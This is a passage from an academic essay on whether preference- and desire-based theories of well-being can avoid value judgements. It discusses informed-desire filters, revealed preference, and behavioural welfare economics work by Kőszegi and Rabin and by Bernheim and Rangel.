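The monk chose in ignorance, so an obvious fix is to ask what he would have wanted if he had known more. Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and prefers medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best one. Ron's *informed* preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for medicine A. Harsanyi defines a person's well-being by her informed preferences and calls actual preferences that conflict with them "mistaken".

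The information has to be about non-evaluative facts, such as what A does to the lungs. If it included the truth about what is good for people, the theory would amount only to the claim that the best life is the one someone would choose if she knew which life was best.

John Rawls raised the most famous difficulty for the informed desire theory. If a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all about her options develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, the theory implies that a life spent doing so is best for her. Some philosophers accept this, provided she really is informed and not suffering from a neurosis.

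Harsanyi doesn't accept it. He requires preferences to be genuine as well as informed, which excludes the preferences of compulsive hand-washers and of people who persuade themselves that they like whatever is fashionable. He groups the grass-counter with the compulsive hand-washers. In doubtful cases, he writes, the more incomprehensible and pointless the behaviour seems, the more plausible it is that a psychological disturbance explains it.

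A psychiatrist could have evidence of a compulsion that doesn't depend on the value of the activity, such as the patient's distress or attempts to stop. But if the grass-counter is calm and content, Harsanyi's only evidence of a compulsion is that her activity looks pointless. That is a judgement about what is worth doing, and few people would diagnose a stamp collector on the same grounds.

The word "relevant" raises a similar problem. James Griffin described a man who dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. Harsanyi replies that the man's informed preference is for caviar *with* a trained palate, and that serving it to him now would do him no good. This seems right, but Harsanyi concedes that his theory works only if we define informed preferences by the relevant information, and somebody has to decide which information is relevant.

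McQuillin and Sugden (2012), in *Reconciling normative and behavioural economics*, go further and call the concepts of "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" "inescapably normative". Suppose that a patient agrees to an operation when she hears that 90 in 100 patients survive it, but refuses when she hears that 10 in 100 die. She has the same information both times, and she may know that the two statements are equivalent yet still feel differently about them. More facts won't reveal which choice expresses her informed preference. Deciding that requires a view about how a person ought to respond to the facts she has.

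### Why improve people's desires at all?

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why a desire theorist should care about informed desires. We put a new battery in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, there would be no reason to repair the watch. Similarly, if our desires make things good for us, it is hard to see why we should correct them, unless we secretly think that they are supposed to match a good that is independent of them.

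In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers that the information gives a person an accurate forecast of what an option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, where the testers vary the order of the flavours and make her cleanse her palate between them. The testers need to know how to let her taste each flavour properly, but not which one she ought to like. Someone who wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible wants the marriage as she imagines it, and in a sense does not want the one she would get.

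This is a good reply to Enoch, and it also helps clarify "relevant", since a fact is relevant if it changes the forecast. But it does not help with the patient, because the forecast is the same under both descriptions of the operation. It doesn't exclude the grass-counter either, if she knows exactly what counting grass is like. Unless Sobel's version adds Harsanyi's judgement about pointless activities, it implies that her life may be going very well.

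Defenders of informed desires also disagree about whether the person must actually have the desire. Sobel imagines that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire for it now, and he thinks that eating it would benefit him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a theory with this implication is an objective list theory that uses desires to find out what belongs on the list. Sobel argues that the pineapple still suits him in particular, and that nobody feels alienated by a parent who says "try it, you might like it". His defence is fair in the case of pineapple, but it is less reassuring when a government gives people things they do not want because they would want them if they knew more.

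### The fully informed adviser

The things a fully informed person would want for herself may be of no use to an ignorant one. For example, someone who knows every street in a city doesn't need a map, but she would want one for a version of herself who was lost. Railton therefore asks what a person's fully informed self would want the actual person to want. His account still refers only to someone's attitudes, so we can state it without saying what is good. Several philosophers doubt that a fully informed self could exist, or that we would have reason to follow her advice.

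Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by Connie Rosati, describes Rosati's two objections. The first is that the adviser may lack authority. Suppose a man upsets his friends by freely pointing out their faults. His adviser needs empathy to understand fully how this feels to them. But if the man lacks empathy, he may not care what his empathetic adviser wants for him, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of him who loves chocolate would.

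Rosati's second objection is that no single person could appreciate every life. A person needs a certain character to appreciate a life from the inside, and a life of sympathetic attention to others requires a different character from a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that no stable personality would remain to prefer one to the other. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, likewise called the approach "unworkable". He argued, for example, that an adviser who has already experienced many possible first kisses cannot experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anyone would. Don Loeb argued that a fully informed counterpart would be so unlike the actual person that it is hard to see why its motives should matter to her good.

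Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the objection about authority by treating a person's ideals as part of their motivations. If the tactless man has an ideal of kindness, he already has a reason to listen to an adviser who understands it, but this doesn't help if he has no such ideal. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that the adviser cannot reasonably want someone to have a desire that would be irrational for him, so her advice depends on what information she could reliably convey to him.

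Norlin suggests letting "full information" mean everything the person is *capable* of knowing. This avoids the strange adviser and makes the theory more like what doctors and friends do when they ask what someone would want if she understood her situation. But if nobody can have all the information, we again have to decide which information matters most.

### Attraction

Heathwood rejects all of these filters and counts only desires for things that a person finds appealing. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who is about to go for a walk in the country when he gets a note from a deeply depressed acquaintance and, with a sinking heart, goes to visit him instead. Gosling says he did not want to visit at all. Yet he went freely, so in another sense he must have wanted to. Heathwood calls a mere disposition to act a *behavioural* desire and distinguishes it from *genuine attraction*,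 the kind of wanting that counts.

This filter handles the pizza case well. You were disposed to let your friend have the slice, but the prospect didn't appeal to you much, so you made a sacrifice. If you would have been delighted to see your friend eat it, Heathwood says that giving it away may have been best for you, which also seems right. The filter explains why a smoker who quits has a terrible month, even though at every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense. And it allows that the football fan benefits from her team's victory.

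Heathwood's test case is a being that plays excellent chess and tries to win but finds nothing appealing. He argues that winning does it no good. Readers who disagree may be imagining Spock from *Star Trek*, but Spock has feelings, so IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is a better comparison. A person with severe depression is a harder case. Mariqueo-Russell discusses the objection that desire theories wrongly imply that severe depression does not reduce well-being. Heathwood's restriction on which desires count seems to strengthen this objection, because someone to whom nothing appeals has few desires that count and so few that can be frustrated. Heathwood could reply that many depressed people find their condition repellent, which would count as a frustrated desire, but this is less convincing for someone who is numb.

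This filter is the easiest to state without a value judgement, because whether something appeals to a person is a psychological question, even if her choices don't settle it. It doesn't depend on what ought to appeal to her, so it admits the desires of someone who is enthusiastic about counting blades of grass or about hurting people.

### Malicious desires

Harsanyi wanted to exclude "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". Otherwise a government that added up satisfied preferences would have to count a sadist's satisfaction in favour of letting him hurt someone.

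The filter is doubtful as a claim about the sadist's own well-being. Suppose an envious shopkeeper has wanted for years to see his rival go bankrupt, and one day it happens. The shopkeeper seems to be better off, which is part of what makes the case unpleasant.

Heathwood is not sure whether Harsanyi meant to exclude malicious preferences from a person's well-being or only from the social total. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi says that "external" preferences, a wider class, should certainly be excluded from the social total, even if some of them still count toward the individual's well-being. It is better to exclude malicious preferences only from the social total, because an official can then admit that the shopkeeper gained from the bankruptcy and still refuse to aim at such gains. Calling a preference "antisocial" is a moral judgement either way, but the official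 now uses that judgement to choose an objective rather than to measure the shopkeeper's well-being.

### Do the filters bring in a view of the good?

Critics of the repaired theories can put their case as an argument with three premises:

1. The desire theory needs a filter, because satisfying some desires does not benefit the person who has them.
2. Any adequate filter selects desires by some standard.
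3. That standard is evaluative.
4. So the repaired theory is no longer purely formal.

A desire theorist could reject the first premise by accepting that the addict benefits from satisfying her craving and Ron from taking the wrong medicine, but few do. The second premise is hard to deny. The third is ambiguous, because a value judgement can enter when we state a filter, when we apply it, or when we explain why we chose it.

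Only some filters need a value judgement when we state or apply them. We can tell whether a preference concerns a whole life, or whether something appeals to a person, without deciding what is good for her, but filters that use words like "relevant", "sensible" or "pointless" require that decision. Informed preferences are also hard to use in practice because we can rarely observe them. Harsanyi suggests looking at what other knowledgeable people want. If most of them value something highly, we may assume that a person who shows no interest in it would value it if she knew more, unless some special disability prevents her from benefiting from it. An official who followed this advice would soon have a list of things that are good for nearly everyone.

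Every theorist relies on value judgements to defend a filter. Heathwood says the evidence for his is that it gives the right answers in the problem cases, and those answers are judgements about who is better off. Harsanyi calls it partly a *moral* requirement to define a person's interests by her own informed preferences, since it would be wrong to impose ours on her.

So the argument supports a weaker claim than its conclusion. Heathwood's theory is value-laden but still formal, because it names no goods. Harsanyi's theory stops being purely formal when he decides that the mathematician's preference is not a real one because counting grass is pointless. The filters that stay closest to psychology also fail to exclude the most awkward cases, and theorists who want to exclude those cases usually rely on an evaluative word like "pointless".

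### Modest conditions

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, thinks a less demanding filter is enough. He distinguishes three versions of the theory. The *actual* version counts the preferences people have. The *ideal* version counts those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. The *informed* version, which he defends, counts those they can form with accurate information and careful judgement. It requires only some degree of information and consistency, and that degree can vary with the person and the choice. The objections of Rosati, Sobel and Loeb therefore apply mostly to the ideal version, which Fumagalli also rejects.

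Fumagalli answers five objections. In the first, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that economists who correct people's preferences picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Sugden says elsewhere that this picture has no psychological foundation. Fumagalli replies that he doesn't need an inner agent, because his conditions are about the preferences themselves, not how the mind produces them.

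The second objection is that economists cannot work out what people's informed preferences are. Fumagalli replies that they often can. They can ask factual questions to check whether someone has understood her options, or track her eyes to see whether she looked at all of them. If she would pay £4 for something when a question is worded one way and £9 when it is worded another, they can at least report the range. A scheme that provides it then passes if it costs her £3 and fails if it costs her £10, but the range does not settle whether it passes at £6. Fumagalli admits that the method may fail if a person's choices are inconsistent in nearly every situation.

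Hausman and others make the third objection, that finding out what someone would prefer is different from finding out what is good for her. Fumagalli replies that most cases are not contested, and that rival theories have contested cases of their own. He also criticises the alternative view that preferences are only evidence of well-being, because we need some theory of well-being to know when the evidence is reliable. Another objection is that economists mean different things by "preference", and he answers that different meanings suit different purposes. The last is that economists should replace preferences with something more fundamental, such as desires, and he answers that the replacements have at least as many problems.

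Fumagalli accepts the first two premises of the argument above but resists the third, because he thinks modest conditions such as accurate information and transitivity identify the right preferences reliably enough. Transitivity is his best example. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay 10p each time to swap her drink for one she prefers. She starts with tea, swaps it for cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, and ends up with her original drink and 30p less. She would rather have kept the money, so we can see that something has gone wrong without a list of goods.

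But transitivity does not determine which of her three preferences to change. If we reverse the first, coffee is best for her. If we reverse the second, cocoa is, and if we reverse the third, tea is. Fumagalli would look at her other choices or let her revise these herself. Experiments suggest that people are often willing to revise such choices, and if she can, nobody else has to make the judgement for her.

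The information condition is harder to defend in this way. Fumagalli says satisfying well-informed preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". If welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences, this is true by definition and gives us no reason to accept the theory. If he measures the payoffs differently, he is using another account of welfare. He could say that well-informed people are better at achieving their own goals, but then he would need to say which of their goals count.

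If the condition is a matter of degree, someone must also decide how much information is enough. A person choosing a morning drink needs very little, and a person choosing an operation needs a lot, because the operation matters more to how her life goes. This rule is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about what matters to her.

Fumagalli largely concedes this. He writes that attempts to reconstruct informed preferences typically depend on evaluative presuppositions about welfare. He attributes this to the concept of welfare, which is both descriptive and evaluative, rather than to his theory. So his denial of the third premise works for transitivity and for plain factual mistakes like Ron's, but not in general. He disagrees with the critics mainly about how much this matters. He is right that hedonists and list theorists make value judgements too, so the need for such judgements is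 no reason to prefer their theories. But it removes one of the main attractions of a preference theory for economists who hoped to leave these judgements to the people they study.

His favourite example of a modest approach, by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, has the same difficulty. On their rule, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. They set aside "ancillary conditions", which are features of the setting that may affect her behaviour but that we do not consider relevant to her welfare. If her choices vary with these conditions, the rule does not determine which option is better for her, unless one of the choices is based on a demonstrable mistake about the options.

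Suppose the woman with the video feed scrolls for two hours when each video starts by itself, but goes to bed when she has to press a button. An economist who treats the automatic start as an ancillary condition finds that her choices between scrolling and sleep conflict. The woman knows what the feed is like, so neither choice rests on a factual mistake. The rule therefore does not determine whether the scrolling is good for her, and the economist would have to decide which setting is the better guide.

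## What choices can and cannot reveal about well-being

Most economists prefer to rely on choices, as the economist studying the video feed has to. They can see what the woman picks, but not what appeals to her or what she would want if she knew more. Once they have seen enough of her choices, they infer a ranking of her options and use it to draw conclusions about her welfare. Inferring the ranking requires only that her choices be consistent, but drawing conclusions about her welfare requires much more, including some assumptions that no choice could confirm.

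### A ranking inferred from choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to build a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Bernheim 2008, *Behavioral Welfare Economics*). He started from what people buy rather than the satisfaction it brings. If a woman buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she *reveals* a preference for the one she buys.

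Her choices yield a ranking only if they are consistent. The basic condition, called the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that if she ever chooses *x* when *y* is available, she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and she spends £10 on four apples and three loaves. She could have bought six apples and two loaves for the same money. The next week apples cost £2 and loaves £1, and she spends £14 on six apples and two loaves, although her first basket would have cost only £11. She has now chosen each basket when she could have had the other, which breaks the axiom.

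Someone who obeys the axiom whenever she chooses from two or three options has a complete and transitive ranking. To see why, suppose that her choices went in a circle, with tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. Now offer her all three. If she takes tea, she takes it with cocoa available, though she earlier chose cocoa with tea available. Coffee and cocoa lead to the same trouble, so she cannot choose in a circle and obey the axiom. A utility function can then represent that ranking. (Purchases at market prices cover only some of the possible choices, so there the economist needs a stronger axiom that also rules out longer circles. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite record of purchases that passes a test of this kind fits some utility function.)

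The numbers in a utility function show only the order of a person's preferences. If she ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe her choices perfectly, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. Her choices cannot show that she gains more by moving from coffee to tea than from cocoa to coffee, or that tea does more for her than for her sister. She also need not be pursuing a goal. Bernheim mentions a proof that people who choose by going down a checklist also obey the weak axiom of revealed preference. For example, a utility function can describe the choices of a shopper who keeps only the kettles with a guarantee, if there are any, and then only the blue ones, if there are any.

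### Willingness to pay

Governments want to know how much people gain as well as whether they gain, and economists use money to measure the size of the gain. Suppose a man who lives beside a noisy road would pay £299 a year for quiet, but not £301. Quiet is then worth about £300 a year to him. An economist can add up these amounts for everyone on the street and compare the total with the cost of a noise barrier.

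The same method works for changes in price. Someone might pay up to £5 for her first coffee of the week, £4 for the second, £3 for the third and nothing for a fourth. If coffee costs £2, she buys three, and pays £6 for what she values at £12. The difference of £6 is her *consumer surplus*. If the price rises to £3.50, she buys two, pays £7 for what she values at £9, and has a surplus of £2. The price rise costs her £4, provided having a little more or less money does not affect how much she would pay for coffee.

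Converting these amounts of money into amounts of welfare requires further assumptions. Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that cost-benefit analysis uses willingness to pay as a sign of preference and preference satisfaction as a measure of welfare.

### From "she chose it" to "it is better for her"

Suppose a woman chose *x* over *y*. An economist who concludes that *x* is better for her usually assumes all of the following:

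1. She knew that both options were open to her.
2. Her beliefs about them were true.
3. She was aiming at her own good.
4. She judged well what would serve it.
5. She would have chosen the same way if someone had presented the options differently.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A shopper who buys an orange without noticing the apples behind it has not revealed a preference for oranges over apples.

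To illustrate choices based on false beliefs, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, imagine a woman betting on a coin that has just come up heads three times. She turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, which is worth $105 on average if the coin is fair. She takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, which is worth $102.50. Because of the gambler's fallacy, she thinks tails is due, so her choice doesn't show that the second bet is better for her.

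An economist who knows about the gambler's mistake can still learn what the gambler likes. After three heads, the gambler also prefers a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If she had no false beliefs, this would suggest that a run of heads makes her want less fruit. A more sensible conclusion is that she expects tails and prefers oranges to apples. But to diagnose the fallacy, the economist had to assume that a dollar is worth as much to her after heads as after tails, an assumption that is surely right but does not come from her bets.

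The economist Amartya Sen is the best-known critic of the assumption that people aim at their own good. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and you are better off if the torture stops. If knowing this does not make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare" (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012). Suppose two people each give £50 to a campaign against torture, one from sympathy and the other from commitment. The first may have bought some relief from distress, while the second may have gained nothing for himself. An observer who sees only the donations cannot tell these cases apart.

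Economists could reply that both donors preferred to give, or they would have kept the money. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, answers that "prefer" has two senses. In an example he takes from Hausman, Jill drinks water at dinner because she has promised her husband to stay sober. She prefers water in the sense that she chooses it after taking everything into account, but in another sense she prefers wine and drinks water anyway. Fanciullo explains the difference using Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to do something and finding it attractive. Choices always follow preferences of the first sort, but well-being has to do with the second. An economist who uses "prefer" for both can infer what is good for Jill from what she chose without noticing that the word's meaning has changed.

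People can also have the facts right and still misjudge what will serve them. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 2004 experiment in which heroin addicts put a price on a dose of a heroin substitute that they would get at a set future time. They valued the dose more if they were deprived of the drug when asked, although they knew that their present state had nothing to do with their state on the later date. Even addicts seem to underestimate a craving they don't currently feel, so an eighteen-year-old who has never been addicted is unlikely to do better.

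In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a famous example of presentation deciding a choice. They asked students to make two decisions, and to look at both before answering. The first was between (A) a sure gain of $240 and (B) a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between (C) a sure loss of $750 and (D) a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people choose A and D. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. According to Kőszegi and Rabin, nobody would choose A and D if shown the combined figures.

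Most defenders of the desire theory count only some desires toward well-being, and a choice doesn't show which kind of desire lay behind it. The simple version of the theory holds that whatever a person wants is good for her, so it might not need the assumptions that she aims at her own good and judges it well.

Field evidence is needed to show how often people's choices go wrong outside the laboratory. But if mistakes and moral commitments were the only problems with inferring well-being from choices, economists could hope to find well-informed people choosing calmly for themselves and trust those choices.

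### Why perfect rationality is not enough

Kőszegi and Rabin argue that an economist cannot tell from a person's choices alone which situations make her better off. They argue that this is true even if she always picks what is best for her from the options she has, and even if the economist can watch her choose as often as he likes.

Choices may not reveal a person's well-being, because it may depend on the options she had as well as on the one she chose. Someone trying to eat less sugar might be happiest with an apple if there is no candy in the house. If there is candy, she is tempted, and eating it is better for her than wanting it and going without. So she takes the candy whenever she can, but she would be better off without the option.

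Let *h*(*x* | *X*) be how well off a person is when she picks *x* from the menu *X*. If she is rational, she picks the option with the highest *h* on that menu. Her choices therefore reveal how options on the same menu compare, but not how one menu compares with another. Suppose menu M contains *a*, which gives her 5, and *b*, which gives her 3, while menu N contains *c*, which gives her 4, and *d*, which gives her 1. She picks *a* from M and *c* from N, so she is better off facing M. If we subtract 3 from everything in M, she still makes the same choices, but she is now better off facing N.

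| | Menu M | Menu N | Her choices | Better menu for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | *a* = 5, *b* = 3 | *c* = 4, *d* = 1 | *a* from M, *c* from N | M (5 against 4) |
| After subtracting 3 in M | *a* = 2, *b* = 0 | *c* = 4, *d* = 1 | *a* from M, *c* from N | N (4 against 2) |

She behaves the same way in both rows, because *a* still beats *b* by 2. Yet a government that gave her M would benefit her in the first row and harm her in the second. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) generalizes this. If a utility function *U*(*X*, *x*) fits all her choices, so does *U*(*X*, *x*) + *W*(*X*), where *W* is any function of the menu alone. *W* adds the same amount to every option on a menu, so it cannot affect what she picks.

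So any record of choices fits the hypothesis that any given menu is best for her, since we can add a large enough number to her well-being from every option on that menu. Kőszegi and Rabin's extreme example is a woman who chooses cake over a painful early death whenever she has the choice. Her choices are consistent with her being best off if death were the only option.

Nobody, including Kőszegi and Rabin, believes this about cake, and they call the theorem trivial once stated. Economists avoid its consequences by assuming that an outcome is equally good for a person whatever else was on the menu, so that *h*(*x* | *X*) = *h*(*x* | *Y*) for any two menus that contain *x*. This is often close enough to the truth. A pear is probably about as good for someone whether or not the shop also had plums. But this assumption about what makes people well off is not derived from observing their choices.

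The assumption is much less safe where people have feelings about choosing. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. They may not mind getting less than the stranger, or they may mind a great deal but mind even more depriving the stranger of $15 to spare their own envy. In the second case, they would be happier if someone else simply gave them $10 each. In a 1989 survey that Kőszegi and Rabin cite, people said they would be less satisfied with a settlement that gave the other side more, even if their own share stayed the same. Either the choices or the survey answers could mislead here, and more choices of the same kind would not help to decide between them.

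### Letting her choose the menu

An obvious remedy is to let the woman choose between M and N. If she picks M, she is presumably better off with M.

But when she chooses between the menus, all four options are open to her, and that has its own effect on her. Say that *b* is a visit to a difficult uncle, and that knowing she could go makes her evening 3 points worse whether she goes or not. That would explain the second row of the table. If she may choose between M and N, she could visit the uncle by choosing M, so her evening is spoiled whichever menu she chooses. The values become *a* = 2, *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and *d* = −2. She chooses M and takes *a*, just as she does in the first row, where the uncle doesn't bother her. Yet in the second row she would have been better off if someone had given her N, which is worth 4 when she can't visit the uncle.

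Bernheim and colleagues describe Norma, who has to divide a sum of money between herself and a friend. She is selfish and would love someone else to give her all of it, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always splits the money equally. She also refuses to hand the decision to someone who will certainly give her everything, because she would be responsible for that too.

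Some researchers measure how much people dislike a decision by what they would give up to avoid it. Their method works if only the last step of a decision stirs feelings, so that Norma would not mind handing the decision over. Bernheim and colleagues see little psychological basis for this assumption. If choosing a dish can be a pleasure or a strain, so can choosing the restaurant. They also prove that no number of further rounds of choice can test the assumption, because both the first round and the last may stir feelings.

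The video feed raises the same problem. Suppose the company adds a setting that closes the feed after an hour, and the woman never turns it on. She may not want a limit. She may wrongly expect to stop without one. Or, as in a case Kőszegi and Rabin describe, she might be happier under a limit someone else imposed but feel weak and humiliated if she set one for herself. The company's records would be the same in all three cases.

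Bernheim and colleagues tested whether such feelings matter in an online experiment with about 2,700 people. In some rounds, participants chose how to divide small sums with a partner, for example between $2 each and $4 for themselves and nothing for the partner. In other rounds, a computer decided the split. After each round, participants rated seven feelings, including guilt, pride and satisfaction with the money. The researchers used the participants' choices to estimate how much weight each feeling carried and converted the result into dollars.

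Any given division was worth more to people when the computer assigned it than when they chose it themselves, and the difference was larger for unequal divisions. People's choices therefore made the fairer division look better for them, relative to the selfish one, than it would have been if someone else had imposed it. In some cases this reversed the ranking of the two divisions. An official who used such choices to measure how much redistribution people want for their own sake would overestimate it.

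This is good evidence that the problem matters in practice, at least for small gifts between strangers. But the researchers solved it by adding data that are not choices, and by assuming that only a person's mental states contribute to her welfare. On that assumption, her friends' contempt for her can never harm her if she never finds out about it. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is contentious and reply that every definition of well-being is controversial.

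### Defining welfare by choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008) had earlier proposed a different solution in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. The rule defines welfare by her choices rather than treating them as signs of something else. When her choices satisfy the standard axioms, it gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference.

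The rule works even for people whose choices are quite inconsistent. Suppose someone chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, but chooses *a* when all three are available. Revealed preference gives no ranking here. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, *a* is better than *b* because she never chooses *b* when *a* is available, and *b* is better than *c* for the same reason. Neither *a* nor *c* is better than the other, because she chooses *c* when only those two are available and *a* when *b* is too. The rule's rankings can never form a cycle. She always chooses something from a menu of three options, which would be impossible if each were worse than one of the others.

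The drawback is that the rule sometimes gives no answer. Bernheim gives the example of a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour but buys nothing when there are thirty. The rule does not determine whether she is right to take the jam, which she does when the decision is easy, or to take nothing, which she does when she faces the full display.

Whether all this answers Kőszegi and Rabin depends on why we should care about choices. Bernheim takes two possible reasons from I. M. D. Little, an economist writing in 1949. One is that people are on the whole likely to be happier the more they can have what they would choose. The other is that it is a good thing for them to have what they would choose, whether or not it makes them happier.

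Norma's case is a problem for the first reason, that choices matter because they are a guide to well-being. She always chooses the equal split, so under the rule the equal split is better for her than having all the money. If we rely on her choices as a guide, we are wrong about her well-being, and no further choice of hers could correct the error. Bernheim could say that she is unusual and that no better guide exists. That may be true, but to assess this claim about how choices relate to well-being, we need some idea of well-being that is independent of choice.

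If we defer to people's choices out of respect, the theorem about menus is not an objection, because we no longer claim that what people choose is good for them. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) uses "welfare" for any measure of how a policy affects individuals, which need not be their well-being. She suggests that a government might defer to people because it respects their autonomy, even if they are sometimes mistaken about their own good. This is a respectable objective for a government, but it is not a way to find out what makes people better off, although the word "welfare" makes it sound like one. It also isn't obvious that respect for Norma requires an equal split when she fervently hopes that someone else will decide otherwise.

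Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel against Robert Sugden, who would go further and rank only people's sets of options. On his criterion, someone is better off if she gains options and loses none. This criterion cannot rank M and N, since neither contains the other, and it counts having candy added to the house as a gain for the person tempted by it.

### Which choices to set aside

Bernheim and Rangel's rule excludes choices that rest on mistakes, so someone has to decide which choices those are. If deciding this requires a view of what is good for people, an economist who uses the rule still needs such a view.

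Bernheim tries to avoid this by separating two parts of a decision. A person first works out what her options are and what each would lead to, and then she picks one. He would discard a choice only if something went wrong in the first part. Suppose a man picks *x* when someone describes the options aloud, and *y* when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark for him to read that part, we should trust the choice of *x*. Thoma's example is a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over the mince pie for inferior sweets because she wrongly thinks it contains meat. We don't need a theory of well-being in either case, because we can turn on the light, or explain what is in the pie, and see whether the choice changes.

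This check works less well when attention is at fault. A patient who is reminded about skin cancer may get nervous and book a test she would not otherwise have booked, even if the reminder told her nothing new. She may have neglected the risk before, or the reminder may have made her give it too much weight. Nobody can attend to everything, so we can't say which choice is the mistake without saying how much attention the risk deserves, and that depends partly on how much it matters to her life.

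Bernheim and Rangel's main example is addiction. They cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated drug use damages the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so that familiar cues make an addict overestimate what the drug will give him. They would discard the choices he makes around such cues and trust those he makes in advance. If the evidence is right, his forecast is factually wrong. But an economist who discards the choice for that reason also makes an assumption about well-being, namely that the forecast was of something that matters, such as how rewarding the drug will be. This assumption is modest, and most theories of well-being would support it.

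Before looking for mistakes, we must also decide what counts as part of an option and what counts as part of the setting. Bernheim suggests asking whether a feature would stay the same if an official chose on the person's behalf. A red car is still red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. Your hunger when you eat is also part of the option, but your hunger when you order is part of the setting. By this test, the fact that Norma made the decision herself is part of the setting, so the rule ignores it, although it is what makes her miserable. If we count it as part of the option instead, no official can give her what she chose, and her choices are no guide to what he should do.

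Many conflicts between choices involve no false belief. A man asked on Monday what he wants for lunch on Tuesday may choose salad, and then on Tuesday choose chips. Some economists trust the earlier choice because temptation had no part in it. Bernheim replies that one could as easily trust the later one, since people may appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Asking the man which choice he would rather follow doesn't settle the question, because he must answer either when he is away from the temptation or when he is facing it. Counting how often he makes each choice doesn't settle it either, since the count depends on which occasions we include. Bernheim would keep both choices and leave the matter undecided. That is consistent and avoids taking a view of the man's good, but it gives no guidance on temptation, where people most often want to know what is good for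 them.

Bernheim also reports a stranger result, that more money at every date need not count as better for people who give extra weight to the present. Suppose a woman can either lock away £60 until she retires or put £70 in an account that will still hold £70 at retirement if she leaves it alone. She knows she would spend the £70 on Saturday, so she locks away the £60. She chose £60 when she could have had £70 at retirement, so under the rule £70 at retirement is not better for her than £60.

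Hardly anyone will accept this. But she has made no mistake about the facts, and she chose as she did because she knows herself well, so the economist has to exclude her choice on some other ground to get the sensible answer. Bernheim suggests excluding decisions that people make in stages, because they may reflect a conflict between a person's aims at different times. He admits that he has no general definition of when choices are coherent enough to count, since any choice is coherent by itself. He also says that anyone who is uncomfortable with the result is implicitly judging that the choice is not a good guide to her welfare. That judgement is easy here because almost everybody agrees, on grounds other than her choice, that she would be better off with the extra £10.

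## Evidence that people's choices miss what makes them happier

To judge whether someone has chosen well, we need evidence other than her choices, such as how she feels afterwards. Economists and psychologists have compared people's choices with how happy they later say they are, for decisions as different as leaving a partner, taking a distant job and staying on Facebook. These reports may be inaccurate, but they can conflict with the choice.

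### Decision utility and experienced utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two things economists have meant by "utility". The *decision utility* of an outcome is the weight it carries in a person's choice, which economists infer from what she picks or would pay. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels while she lives through it, which is roughly what Bentham meant by the word. Economists doubted that they could measure feelings, and they also thought they had no need to, because a rational person who wants to feel good will choose whatever feels best.

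That argument fails if people can't predict or remember their feelings. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful electric shock whenever he uses it. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

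People with normal memories make a milder version of this mistake. Patients in a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy and later rated the procedure as a whole. Their overall ratings correlated with the average of their discomfort ratings at the worst moment and the last one (0.67), but hardly at all with how long the procedure took (0.03), although some procedures took much longer than others.

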